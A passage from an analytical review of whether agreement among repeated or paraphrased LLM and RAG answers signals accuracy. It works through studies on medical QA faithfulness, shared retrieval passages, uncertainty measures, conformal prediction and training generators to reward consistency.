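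$$A_n = \frac{0.95 \times 0.8^n}{0.95 \times 0.8^n + 0.95 \times 10 \times 0.02^n + 0.05}$$

The numerator is the share of questions with $n$ matching right answers. The last two terms of the denominator are the shares with $n$ matching wrong answers, the first by coincidence and the second because of a fixed error.

| Replies that must all agree | Accuracy of the answers given | Right answers per 1,000 questions | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
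|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 760 | 240 |
| 2 | 92% | 608 | 54 |
| 5 | 86% | 311 | 50 |
| 10 | 67% | 102 | 50 |

The second reply removes nearly all the scattered errors. Almost all the remaining errors are fixed ones, which pass every further test. Right answers can fail these tests, because each extra reply has a 20% chance of breaking the agreement. By ten replies, the system withholds 85% of its answers, and a third of those it still gives are wrong.

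Taking the most common of ten replies works much better here. The system answers every question, and its accuracy approaches 95% because the right answer is the most common one for nearly all of the 95%. Per 1,000 questions, it gives the same 50 wrong answers as the rule that all ten replies must agree, but it gives about 950 right answers, compared with 102 under that rule.

The stricter rule is dangerous because a doctor may trust an answer more when ten replies agree than when two do, although in this model she should trust it less. The rule doesn't expose patients to more wrong answers in total.

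The decline in accuracy after two replies depends on the assumption that fixed errors recur more consistently than right answers. Requiring another matching reply raises accuracy only if that reply repeats right answers more often than wrong ones. In the model, each new reply repeats a right answer 80% of the time. The second reply repeats a wrong answer only 22% of the time, but when the first two replies agree on a wrong answer, the third repeats it 93% of the time, so accuracy peaks at two replies.

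Real models also always get some questions right. Suppose the system is always right on half of all questions, always gives the same wrong answer on 5%, and behaves as before on the remaining 45%. Accuracy on questions where all replies agree then falls only from 94% with two replies to 92% with ten. It never drops below 91%, however many replies must agree, because the system is right on 91% of the questions it always answers the same way.

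Accuracy can rise or fall as agreement increases. GPT-4.1's majority answers on GPQA were right 52% of the time when at least 80% of the replies agreed, and 59% when all 50 did. In Bahuguna's main test, Llama-3-8B was less accurate on the problems where its answers agreed most than on those where they agreed least, although the high-agreement group had only 21 of the 151 problems. A hospital couldn't tell which pattern applied to its own system without checking the accuracy of answers at several levels of agreement.

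### A clinical study that goes too far

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) make the stronger claim in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* that consistent answers tend to have worse reasons behind them. They tested six models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, asking each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. They measured *answer consistency* as the share of the ten replies that gave the same answer.

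They also measured whether a model's explanation named what its answer really depended on, which they call faithfulness. (This is different from faithfulness to retrieved documents.) The model listed five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers deleted each one from the question in turn and asked again. The score is the share of deletions that changed the answer:

$$\text{CFS} = \frac{\text{number of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer}}{\text{number of cited concepts}}$$

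In one case, a newborn had a cleft palate and a heart defect. The model's answer stayed the same after the researchers deleted the facial features but changed after they deleted the heart defect. Three of its five concepts passed the test, for a score of 0.6. The average score across all models and questions was 0.233.

The score correlated negatively with answer consistency (−0.466), so models that repeated their answers more tended to score lower. Bolla and colleagues conclude that a model that always gives the same answer may be relying on a stable shortcut rather than stable reasoning.

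The correlation is weak evidence for this, because unstable answers raise the score even when the deleted phrases are irrelevant. Suppose a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time at random. Two replies to the unchanged question will differ 42% of the time ($2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3$). Deleting five irrelevant phrases would therefore give it an average score of 0.42, while a model that always answered A would score zero on the same phrases. Correcting for this would require subtracting the rate at which the answer changes when nothing is deleted, which the score doesn't do.

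The same flaw affects the result that right answers had lower scores than wrong ones (0.212 versus 0.398), since right answers also tend to be more stable. A low score can even be a sign of good reasoning. If four findings in a case all point to the same diagnosis, a careful doctor would keep that diagnosis after one finding was deleted.

Comparing the six models gives a picture that is more favourable to consistency.

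| Model | Accuracy | Answer consistency | Same answer after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| MiniMax | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| MedGemma | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

More accurate models were broadly more consistent, whether the researchers repeated a question or reworded it. Six models are too few to establish a firm rule, and the pattern doesn't show whether a particular consistent answer is right. Even MedGemma, the best of the six, gave its usual answer in 96% of replies but was right in only 87%. If both figures describe the same replies, at least 9% of them gave the usual answer and were wrong.

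## Whether retrieval makes agreement more or less trustworthy

Most of the errors in the previous section came from models answering from memory. A RAG system can also go wrong by retrieving a document that is false, outdated, incomplete or about something else. If every wording of a question leads to the same document and the generator follows it, consistency should rise, but accuracy should rise only if the document has none of these faults.

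### What agreement shows depends on the documents

Suppose the retriever picks a correct rheumatology leaflet for all three wordings of the methotrexate question, and every answer is "weekly". The agreement shows that the generator gets the same answer from the leaflet each time, but it doesn't show whether the leaflet is right.

Three answers of "daily" from the same oncology document, as in the earlier example, would not independently confirm each other, because they all depend on one source.

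If each wording retrieves a different document, three answers of "weekly" are better evidence, since they would be wrong only if all three documents led the generator to the same mistake. Disagreement is also more useful, because it can expose a bad document that the other wordings didn't retrieve. But different documents aren't always independent, since three web pages may all repeat one old guideline. The generator may also ignore its documents and answer from what it learned in training. Longpre and colleagues (2021), whom Hagström and colleagues cite, found that a model may do this when a document contradicts that training.

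Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the passages a retriever might return state the right answer, the rest are spread evenly over five wrong answers, and the generator always gives the answer stated in its passage. If two wordings of a question each get their own randomly chosen passage, the answers agree 51% of the time, and 96% of the matching answers are right. If both wordings get the same passage, the answers always agree, but only 70% of them are right. Sharing the passage nearly doubles consistency without changing accuracy, and it makes agreement much weaker evidence that an answer is right. If the wordings get separate passages but all the bad passages state the same wrong answer, 84% of matching answers are right.

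### Giving every wording the same documents

The fixed-passage test in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* is a real comparison of this kind. The table lists accuracy beside the consistency scores already given for Llama-3.1-8B, and shows how both changed from separate to shared passages, in percent. Accuracy is measured by relaxed match for the first four datasets and by an LLM judge for the last two. The last column is consistency minus accuracy and applies only to questions with one right answer.

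| Dataset | Consistency | Accuracy on paraphrases | Minimum share of pairs agreeing on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8 → 88.5 | 73.3 → 75.0 | 4.5 → 13.5 |
| HotpotQA | 62.5 → 71.9 | 42.4 → 39.4 | 20.1 → 32.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 65.5 → 76.4 | 32.7 → 33.3 | 32.8 → 43.1 |
| MuSiQue | 48.2 → 69.7 | 11.0 → 15.0 | 37.2 → 54.7 |
| ELI5 | 62.8 → 74.2 | 71.3 → 70.3 | – |
| Natural Questions | 53.2 → 68.2 | 58.8 → 57.9 | – |

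Agreement rose by 9 to 21 points, with an average of 13. Accuracy rose on three datasets and fell on three, with an average change of only 0.2 points. The paper calls the accuracy changes minor, and the three-point fall on HotpotQA could be chance. But if accuracy hardly changed, much of the new agreement can't come from more right answers.

One likely reason is that all the wordings now depend on a single search. When each wording retrieves its own passages, some may find the one that contains the answer while others miss it. When they share passages, either all of them have the answer or none do. Average accuracy can stay the same while mixed sets of answers become all right or all wrong. A hospital would then lose some of the disagreements that could have helped staff notice a bad answer.

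With shared passages, the minimum share of pairs agreeing on a wrong answer rose on all four short-answer datasets. The true share may not have risen, because with separate passages it may already have been well above its minimum. The evidence for a rise is stronger on MuSiQue, where only 48.2% of pairs agreed on any answer, right or wrong, with separate passages, while at least 54.7% agreed on a wrong answer with shared ones. Agreement on wrong answers therefore rose by at least 6.5 points, even though accuracy improved from 11% to 15%. However, the measurement errors discussed earlier could erase that margin.

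The smaller Qwen-2.5-3B, tested on five of the datasets, showed the same pattern more clearly. Sharing the passages raised its agreement by 8 to 27 points but didn't raise its accuracy on any of them. On MuSiQue, agreement rose from 49.5% to 67.3% while accuracy fell from 8.0% to 7.7%, so Llama's gain in accuracy there may not carry over to other models.

### Overlap between documents changes what a match means

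*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* also grouped the Natural Questions results by how much the passages retrieved for different wordings of a question overlapped. 41.5% of answer pairs agreed when the overlap was below 20%, 54.0% when it was between 20% and 50%, and 64.9% when it was above 50%.

Most of the difference in agreement between the three groups probably came from the passages, rather than from low-overlap questions being harder to answer consistently. When every wording got the same passages, agreement was almost equal in the three groups, at 67.0%, 68.4% and 69.2%, so the generator was about as sensitive to phrasing in each. Sharing passages added 25.5 points of agreement where overlap had been low and only 4.3 where it had been high.

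This makes a single consistency score hard to interpret. When overlap is high, the score mostly measures whether the generator reads similar passages the same way, so a system could score 65% just because its retriever keeps returning the same passages. Matching answers are harder to get when overlap is low, and they may be better evidence because they draw on more separate sources. The breakdown by overlap includes only consistency scores, so it doesn't show whether matching answers were right more often when overlap was low.

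### Shared documents have to be relevant

Hagström and colleagues ran an earlier version of the shared-passage experiment in 2023. They tested Atlas on 21,830 facts, such as where Anne Redpath died, by giving it several wordings of a sentence with the answer missing. Atlas chose from a fixed list of possible answers and normally retrieved 20 Wikipedia passages for each wording. The table shows the results, in percent, when they changed the passages.

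| Passages | Consistency | Accuracy in one standard wording | Facts answered correctly in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved separately for each wording | 74 | 80 | 42 |
| Same relevant passages for all wordings | 79 | 80 | 48 |
| Same passages about another subject | 61 | 42 | 23 |
| Same random passages | 58 | 42 | 22 |
| No passages | 60 | 41 | 24 |

Sharing relevant passages raised the proportion of facts that Atlas got right in every wording from 42% to 48%, so some of the additional agreement was on right answers. Accuracy stayed at 80%, but it was measured on only one wording of each fact and so understates the improvement.

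Irrelevant passages lowered Atlas's scores to about what they were with no passages, but did not make it consistently wrong. This suggests that it mostly ignored the passages and answered from memory. The same happened even when the passages covered the same kind of fact about another subject, such as where someone else died, and so probably contained tempting wrong answers. A bad document is more dangerous if it seems to answer the question, as an oncology leaflet does when the patient asks about methotrexate.

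The experiment also gives some support to the view that retrieval makes agreement more trustworthy. The correct answer tended to appear more often in the retrieved passages when two wordings got the same answer than when they got different ones. Agreement was therefore a weak sign that the retriever had found good evidence.

Atlas is much smaller than current generators, so its response to irrelevant documents may not apply to newer systems.

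### Answers can become more uniform when retrieval makes them wrong

The same issue affects sampling consistency, where a system answers one wording repeatedly from the same documents. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five axioms for how an uncertainty measure should respond when a model receives documents. They compare the model's answer and uncertainty with and without documents.

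They tested seven measures on two small, older models, Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B, using 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. The measures included semantic entropy and several others based on word probabilities or on the similarity of ten sampled answers. One, EigV, is a graded count of the different meanings among the samples. It equals 1 if all ten have the same meaning and 10 if they have nothing in common.

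The table lists the axioms with EigV's average values for Llama2-chat on PopQA, a dataset with many questions about little-known people and things. The first four rows use documents found by a standard retriever, and the last uses a deliberately irrelevant document.

| What happens when the model gets documents | What uncertainty should do | EigV without documents | EigV with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
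| The answer stays the same and the documents support it | Fall | 2.03 | 1.14 |
| The answer stays the same and the documents contradict it | Rise | 2.09 | 1.27 |
| A contradicted answer changes to a supported one | Fall | 4.73 | 1.11 |
| A supported answer changes to a contradicted one | Rise | 2.56 | 1.41 |
| The answer stays the same and the documents are unrelated | Stay about the same | 2.27 | 2.22 |

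Uncertainty fell on every measure when retrieval helped, as it should, but it generally also fell when retrieval didn't help. When the model changed a right answer to a wrong one after reading documents, EigV fell from 2.56 to 1.41 and semantic entropy from 4.19 to 3.41, though both should have risen. The model repeated its new wrong answers more consistently than it had repeated the right ones.

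No measure fully satisfied the two axioms that require uncertainty to rise, or the axiom for unrelated documents. EigV satisfied the unrelated-document axiom on PopQA but failed it on the other two datasets, where it rose.

The samples still gave some indication of correctness. With documents, EigV averaged 1.27 to 1.41 for wrong answers and 1.11 to 1.14 for right ones, a small difference on a scale from 1 to 10. Soudani and colleagues found that the measures often separated right answers from wrong ones less well once the model had retrieved documents, except when it was given a document known to be relevant.

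Even an irrelevant document could make the samples agree. Across all PopQA questions, it lowered Llama2-chat's average EigV from 4.25 to 2.28. EigV hardly moved on questions where the answer stayed the same, so nearly all of that drop must have come from questions where the answer changed. With Mistral, an irrelevant document lowered EigV from 4.18 to 1.08, the same value as with the right document. Some of this agreement may be harmless, if the models kept replying that the document didn't contain the answer.

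The main test of the axioms is imperfect because Soudani and colleagues counted an answer as supported by the documents if it matched the known answer, and as contradicted if it didn't. But a wrong answer may come from a document that supports it, or from one that doesn't mention the subject. They therefore repeated the test with an entailment model, which compared each answer with the documents directly, and found the same failures.

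The axioms also assume that the documents are true and don't contradict each other. If a model first answered "weekly" and then changed to "daily" after reading the oncology document, a measure that followed the axioms would treat "daily" as a supported answer and assign it higher certainty. A measure that satisfied all five axioms would be more sensitive to what the documents state, but it wouldn't protect anyone from an incorrect document.

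### Checking the documents as well as the answers

Soudani and colleagues partly repaired the measures by multiplying each uncertainty score by a factor that depends mainly on whether the documents support the answer. If $E$ is how closely the answers with and without documents match, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are how well the documents support the answer given without them and the one given with them, the new score is

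$$U_{\text{new}} = (1.2 - 0.05E - 0.05R_1 - 0.9R_2)\,U$$

where $U$ is the original score, and $E$, $R_1$ and $R_2$ range from 0 to 1. They chose the weights using questions with known answers. If the model gives the same fully supported answer with and without documents, the factor is 0.2. If it gives the same answer both times but the documents don't support it, the factor is 1.15. Ten identical answers, for which EigV is 1, would therefore score 0.2 with support and 1.15 without it.

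Semantic entropy's AUROC for Llama2-chat rose from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA when a fact-checking model judged the support. Since the samples were unchanged, the gain came from information that agreement alone doesn't provide. However, the correction can't help the discrete version of semantic entropy when all ten answers are identical, because the score is then zero and multiplying it by any factor leaves it at zero.

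Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata also found that looking at the passages can help where agreement fails. One of their datasets, RefuNQ, has questions about things that don't exist. The retriever still returns five passages for such a question, and the model, they suggest, then tends to answer confidently. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.61 on RefuNQ for the three main models, not much better than guessing. Their own passage-based score reached 0.80 to 0.82.

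### Retrieval can raise accuracy without reducing uncertainty

*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measures the accuracy and uncertainty of eight RAG methods on multiple-choice questions made from eight datasets, which cover healthcare, programming, science, mathematics and general text. It measures uncertainty without comparing repeated answers, and it doesn't test whether answers agree across paraphrases.

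Its uncertainty measure comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that produces a set of plausible answers instead of one. The model gives each option a probability, and every option that passes a cut-off goes into the set. The researchers set the cut-off using questions with known answers, so that the set contains the right answer for a required share of questions, about 90% in most of their tests. A set with one option means that the system is certain, and a larger set means that it can't rule out the alternatives.

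Unlike counting matching answers, this method loosens the cut-off and produces larger sets if a system is often confident and wrong on the questions with known answers. But the guarantee is for the average over similar questions, so a particular set can still leave out the right answer.

The table compares basic RAG with no retrieval for Llama-3.1-8B on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Subject | Accuracy | Average number of options in the set |
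|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer | Health claims | 45% → 54% | 2.62 → 2.65 |
| SciFact | Scientific claims | 45% → 70% | 2.59 → 1.94 |
| LCA | Computer code | 21% → 76% | 4.64 → 2.46 |
| ODEX | Computer code | 88% → 86% | 1.66 → 1.69 |

On SciFact and LCA, retrieval made the system both more accurate and more certain. On HealthVer, the system was right more often with retrieval but ruled out no more options than before. It kept 2.65 options on average, which rules out very little, since the least certain of the eight methods kept 3.00. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern on the HealthVer questions that the model got wrong without retrieval, where retrieval improved accuracy but left the sets of options about the same size.

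Across methods, higher accuracy generally went with smaller sets (a correlation of −0.76). Each data point is one method's average, and there are only a few methods, so the correlation is weak evidence of whether a confident answer to a particular question is right. One method, REPLUG, had large sets despite accuracy close to that of the best methods. Its sets were large because it processes each document separately and combines the resulting probabilities, which apparently preserved disagreements that other systems lost by reading all the documents together.

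Nguyen and colleagues then added ten irrelevant documents to the ten that the retriever had selected. On LCA and DialFact, a set of claims made in conversations, most methods became less accurate and less certain. On ODEX, where the model already did well without retrieval, the extra documents made little difference.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Soudani and colleagues that irrelevant documents reduce uncertainty, but the two experiments differed. Soudani and colleagues gave the model only irrelevant documents, whereas URAG mixed them with documents that the retriever had chosen. The two studies also measured uncertainty differently. A model may repeat what an irrelevant document says when it has nothing better to use, but be distracted by that document when it also has better ones.

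### Outdated and conflicting sources in medicine and law

A retriever can find a document that is on the right subject but gives the wrong answer because it is out of date or leaves out a warning. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether pregnant women can drink coffee. One document states that coffee is safe in pregnancy, and another warns that too much can be risky. A model that relies on the first may give a confident but incomplete answer. If every wording of the question retrieves both documents and the model always relies on the first, its answers will agree, but all of them will omit the warning.

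*When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested six openly available models on biomedical questions with correct, incorrect and conflicting documents. Correct evidence improved accuracy and *calibration* (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), while incorrect evidence sharply reduced both. When a correct document appeared with a contradictory one, reversing their order changed some answers and the models' confidence in them. The study measured consistency across document orders but not across paraphrases.

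The order effect also reveals a weakness in retriever consistency, which ignores the order of the documents. Two wordings of a question could retrieve the same documents, for 100% overlap, and still get different answers because the documents are in a different order. If the wrong document always comes first, the system may give the same wrong answer every time, even though the right document is also in the prompt. Shuffling the documents between answers could expose such an error even if rewording the question does not.

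Carefully written medical sources can still conflict because they were written at different times or for different readers. *Contradictions in Context* (2025), a study of contradictory evidence in healthcare RAG, used consumer medicine information from Australia's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, and research articles from PubMed. A consumer leaflet gives patients practical instructions, whereas an article may report a single trial that later research overturned. If a system retrieved the same old article for every wording of a question, its answers could be consistent and faithful to that article but contradict the current leaflet.

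Legal research has a similar problem, since courts overrule earlier decisions and legislatures change the law. LexisNexis advertised its research tool, Lexis+ AI, as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Even if every citation is real, the answer can be wrong, because the linked decision may no longer be good law or may not support the statement that cites it.

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, with GPT-4 for comparison. It counted hallucinated and incomplete answers, and found hallucinations in both companies' products, although both companies had claimed that retrieval largely prevented them. These counts don't measure consistency across wordings, so they don't show whether a lawyer who reworded her question would have got a different answer or the same error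 again.

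## Whether training for consistency makes answers more accurate

Developers can make a RAG system more consistent by training its generator to give matching answers to paraphrases of a question. This should also make it more accurate if its wrong answers vary from one wording to another, because the right answer is then the one that different wordings are most likely to share. But if its most common answer to a question is wrong, the training will spread that error to wordings that used to get the right answer.

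*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* tests whether training for consistency makes answers more accurate, using a trained system called Con-RAG (information-consistent RAG). Consistency and accuracy both rose when the reward included the correct answers. When the reward was for consistency alone, consistency still rose, but the evidence that accuracy also rose is weak.

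### How the training works

Con-RAG leaves the retriever alone and changes only the generator. For each training question, the steps are:

1. A larger model writes six wordings of the question, and the retriever picks passages for each one separately.
2. The generator writes four answers to each wording, with random variation switched on, which makes 24 answers.
3. Each answer gets a reward equal to its average similarity to the answers for the other five wordings.
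4. The software subtracts the average reward for that wording and divides by the standard deviation.
5. The update makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and answers with below-average rewards less likely.

If $o_{ij}$ is answer $j$ to wording $i$, with $n$ wordings and $g$ answers to each, the reward is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)g} \sum_{u \neq i} \sum_{m=1}^{g} \text{sim}(o_{ij}, o_{um})$$

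The similarity function is BLEU, which counts shared words. To save computation, the researchers compared each answer with three others chosen at random instead of all 20. The normalised reward, called the *advantage*, is

$$\hat{A}_{ij} = \frac{r_{ij} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for wording $i$. Normalising in this way comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning for language models.

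Nothing in these formulas refers to the truth. If the developers know the correct answer $y^*$, they can add an accuracy term:

$$r_{ij}^{\text{final}} = \alpha\, r_{ij} + \gamma\, \text{F1}(o_{ij}, y^*)$$

F1 measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one, and the researchers gave both terms a weight of 1. They used this version for short answers. For long answers they rewarded agreement alone, and subtracted a penalty from the training objective:

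$$\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The *KL divergence* $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, have drifted from those of a reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty discourages the model from replacing sensible answers with the same empty phrase every time. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.05 for long answers and to zero for short ones.

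### When the wrong answer is the popular one

Suppose the methotrexate question is worded three ways and the model answers each wording twice. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ. Suppose also that four of the six answers are "daily".

| Wording | Answers | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | daily, weekly | 0.75, 0.25 | +1, −1 |
| Second | daily, daily | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 |
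| Third | weekly, daily | 0.25, 0.75 | −1, +1 |

The "daily" answer to the first wording matches three of the four answers to the other wordings, while the "weekly" answer matches only one. The update therefore makes "daily" more likely wherever the model was undecided. The second wording doesn't affect the update because its two answers earn the same reward.

BLEU doesn't prevent this. If the answers were "once a day" and "once a week", they would share two of their three words, and the rewards for the first wording would be 0.92 and 0.75. But normalising stretches this smaller gap back to +1 and −1.

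The accuracy term prevents it in this example. "Weekly" would score 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 and "daily" would score 0.75, so the update would favour the right answer in the first and third wordings. The model would still learn nothing from the second wording, since neither answer to it is right.

### Results with correct answers in the reward

The table shows percentages for Llama-3.1-8B before and after training with both terms. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, is agreement minus relaxed match, which gives the minimum share of pairs that agree on a wrong answer.

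| Dataset | Agreement | Exact match | Relaxed match | Minimum agreeing on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8 → 91.3 | 56.0 → 77.0 | 74.0 → 83.0 | 3.8 → 8.3 |
| HotpotQA | 62.5 → 73.6 | 37.0 → 45.0 | 42.0 → 48.0 | 20.5 → 25.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 65.5 → 77.8 | 28.0 → 39.0 | 37.0 → 40.0 | 28.5 → 37.8 |
| MuSiQue | 48.2 → 72.3 | 8.0 → 23.0 | 12.0 → 25.0 | 36.2 → 47.3 |

Agreement and accuracy rose on every dataset. Exact match exaggerates some of the gains because it marks a right answer with extra words as wrong, while relaxed match accepts it. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact match rose by 11 points and relaxed match by only three, which suggests that much of the improvement was probably in how the model phrased its answers.

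These results don't show how much the agreement reward contributed, because the model was also learning from correct answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on those answers, with no reward for agreement, raised relaxed match on MuSiQue to 23.0%, nearly as high as Con-RAG's 25.0%. On HotpotQA, fine-tuning reached 47.2% and Con-RAG reached 48.0%. But on TriviaQA, fine-tuning lowered relaxed match from 74.0% to 29.0%, so it isn't a dependable baseline.

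### More right answers and more consistent errors

On MuSiQue, training raised the share of right answers from 12.0% to 25.0%. It also raised the minimum share of pairs agreeing on a wrong answer from 36.2% to 47.3%.

Together with the agreement rate before training, the higher minimum very nearly proves that the true share of pairs agreeing on a wrong answer rose. Before training, 48.2% of pairs agreed on an answer, right or wrong. If at least 1% of pairs agreed on a right answer, at most 47.2% agreed on a wrong one, which is below the minimum after training. The earlier doubts about refusals, the LLM judge and relaxed match still apply to this comparison.

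Whether this is an improvement depends on how people use the system. A user who asks once is better off, since her chance of a right answer has doubled. A hospital that relies on disagreement to catch errors is in a different position. A second wording can expose a wrong answer only if the two answers differ, so the share of errors it can expose is at most

$$\frac{1 - C}{1 - a}$$

where $C$ is the share of pairs that agree and $a$ is accuracy. On MuSiQue this ceiling fell from 59% to 37%. The model made fewer errors after training, but at least 63% of those that remained would survive a second wording.

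Training may have made agreement slightly better evidence that an answer is right. On MuSiQue, at most 25% of the agreeing pairs were right before training (12.0 out of 48.2) and at most 35% afterwards (25.0 out of 72.3). At either rate, most matching answers would be wrong.

### When agreement is the only reward

The paper separates the two rewards in one experiment, with Qwen-2.5-3B on TriviaQA. The figures are percentages, and the last column is again calculated.

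| Reward | Agreement | Exact match | Relaxed match | Minimum agreeing on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.0 | 42.0 | 58.0 | 15.0 |
| Agreement only | 79.0 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 20.0 |
| Accuracy only | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 14.6 |
| Both | 81.8 | 60.0 | 68.0 | 13.8 |

The paper cites the rise in exact match from 42.0% to 51.5% as evidence that training for agreement improves accuracy. Relaxed match rose by only one point, which suggests that the model mostly learned to give the same answers in fewer words. Relaxed match may understate the gain a little, since a shorter answer has fewer chances to contain the right name by accident. Even so, agreement rose by six points, more than a one-point gain in accuracy can explain.

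Results with the combined reward are better evidence for the paper's claim. Adding the agreement term to the accuracy term raised relaxed match from 60.4% to 68.0%, and the minimum share of consistent errors fell slightly. This may be because the accuracy term makes right answers more common, and the agreement term then rewards answers to other wordings of the question for matching them.

For long answers, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on agreement alone and used an LLM judge to assess accuracy. They also tested each trained model on a dataset it hadn't trained on, to see whether it had merely learned stock answers.

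| Trained on | Tested on | Agreement | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | ELI5 | 62.8 → 72.7 | 74.0 → 78.0 |
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 53.2 → 59.3 | 61.0 → 59.0 |
| Natural Questions | ELI5 | 62.8 → 69.5 | 74.0 → 74.0 |
| ELI5 | Natural Questions | 53.2 → 56.8 | 61.0 → 57.0 |

Agreement rose in all four tests, by 6.6 points on average. Accuracy rose in one, fell in two and stayed the same in one, for an average drop of 0.5 points. The training evidently makes answers more consistent in general, but this made little difference to accuracy in these tests.

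On Natural Questions, Con-RAG also had higher judged accuracy (59.0%) than a version of GRPO that rewarded similarity to the reference answers (52.0%). The paper suggests that agreement may be a more effective training signal than a single reference answer. But the untrained system scored 61.0%, so neither kind of training improved accuracy on this dataset.

### A large gain that temperature mostly explains

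The most impressive result from training without correct answers is for Qwen-2.5-3B on ELI5, where judged accuracy rose from 38.0% to 58.0%. The untrained model was tested at a temperature of 0. Raising the temperature to 0.5, with nothing else changed, increased its score to 52.0%, a gain of 14 of the 20 points. A fair comparison would run each model at its best temperature.

Another of the paper's experiments supports the same conclusion. It replaced BLEU with exact match, so an answer earned a reward only if it was identical to another. Long answers sampled at random are hardly ever identical, so nearly all the rewards should have been zero and the model should have learned almost nothing. Yet its judged accuracy was 49.0%, 11 points above the untrained score. Small changes to this model, or to how it picks words, seem to greatly affect its accuracy on ELI5, whatever the reward.

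The paper reports no error bars, and its NeurIPS checklist marks the question about statistical significance as not applicable. Most of the accuracy scores are whole percentages, as they would be if each test had 100 questions. With a test that small, the four-point gain on ELI5 would be four questions, and a score of 74% would have a margin of error of about nine points.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* nevertheless states in its abstract that Con-RAG significantly improves both consistency and accuracy, even when trained without correct answers. An appendix describes the more modest goal of improving consistency without compromising accuracy, and calls accuracy gains "a welcome byproduct". But it also cites the TriviaQA and ELI5 results as evidence that rewarding agreement alone makes answers more accurate. The Llama results on long answers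 fit the modest goal much better than the abstract's claim.

### Two explanations for the accuracy gains

The paper gives two reasons why training for agreement might improve accuracy. The first is that paraphrases act as extra training data. A model that sees six wordings of a question has to learn what they have in common, much like an image classifier that learns to recognise a cat from cropped and flipped photographs.

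This would explain a benefit from training on paraphrases, but not from rewarding agreement among them. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) separated the two in robots that follow written instructions. Adding a consistency reward to training on paraphrases lowered the robots' success rate by 2.8 points at one strength and raised it by 1.2 points at another, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. The TriviaQA experiment with Qwen suggests more of a benefit, since the combined reward did better than the accuracy reward alone. Question answering may differ from robotics here, or the gap might shrink if the TriviaQA experiment were repeated.

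The paper's second explanation, which also underlies self-consistency and semantic entropy, is that a right answer recurs across wordings and documents more reliably than an invented one. Rewarding agreement would then favour content that several sets of documents support. This should work on questions where the system's most common answer is already right. On MuSiQue, the untrained system was right 12% of the time, so its most common answer was usually wrong.

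Some of the added agreement may not reflect support from the documents. On Natural Questions, training raised agreement most, from 41.5% to 55.2%, among questions whose wordings retrieved mostly different passages. Where the passages mostly overlapped, it rose only from 64.9% to 67.5%. Matching answers are normally more convincing when they come from different documents, because several sources then support the answer. That no longer holds if the model has learned to give the same answer whatever the documents contain. The accuracy figures aren't broken down by overlap, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

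### Collapse onto empty agreement

A model that earns rewards only for matching answers could maximise them by giving every wording the same useless reply. The paper lists several warning signs:

- The answers share more words, while the LLM judge finds less agreement in content or lower accuracy.
- The answers get shorter or less varied.
- The KL divergence from the original model grows quickly.

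Fine-tuning on reference answers raised word overlap on Natural Questions from 14.2% to 37.1%, but judged agreement fell from 53.2% to 36.2% and judged accuracy from 61.0% to 22.0%. Con-RAG didn't show this pattern. When the researchers replaced BLEU with BERTScore, which compares meanings more than words, word overlap fell but judged agreement and accuracy hardly changed. The added agreement therefore didn't come only from repeating stock phrases.

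As a safeguard, the paper recommends including the accuracy term whenever correct answers are available. When they aren't, it recommends starting with a small KL penalty and adjusting it based on accuracy on questions kept out of training, rather than on the training reward, which rises as the penalty weakens.

Most of these safeguards detect empty answers, not confident wrong ones. If a model that used to alternate between "weekly" and "daily" now consistently gives the wrong answer, "daily", its answers share more words, the judge finds more agreement, and their length stays the same. The KL divergence may barely change, because "daily" was already likely. Only the accuracy check on separate questions could reveal the problem, and it requires a person or judge model that can identify the right dose.

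### Majority votes as rewards

Researchers have studied the danger of rewarding a wrong consensus more closely in mathematics, with a method called *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL). The model answers each question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. Like Con-RAG, TTRL bases its reward entirely on the model's agreement with itself, but it repeats the same wording of each question and uses no documents.

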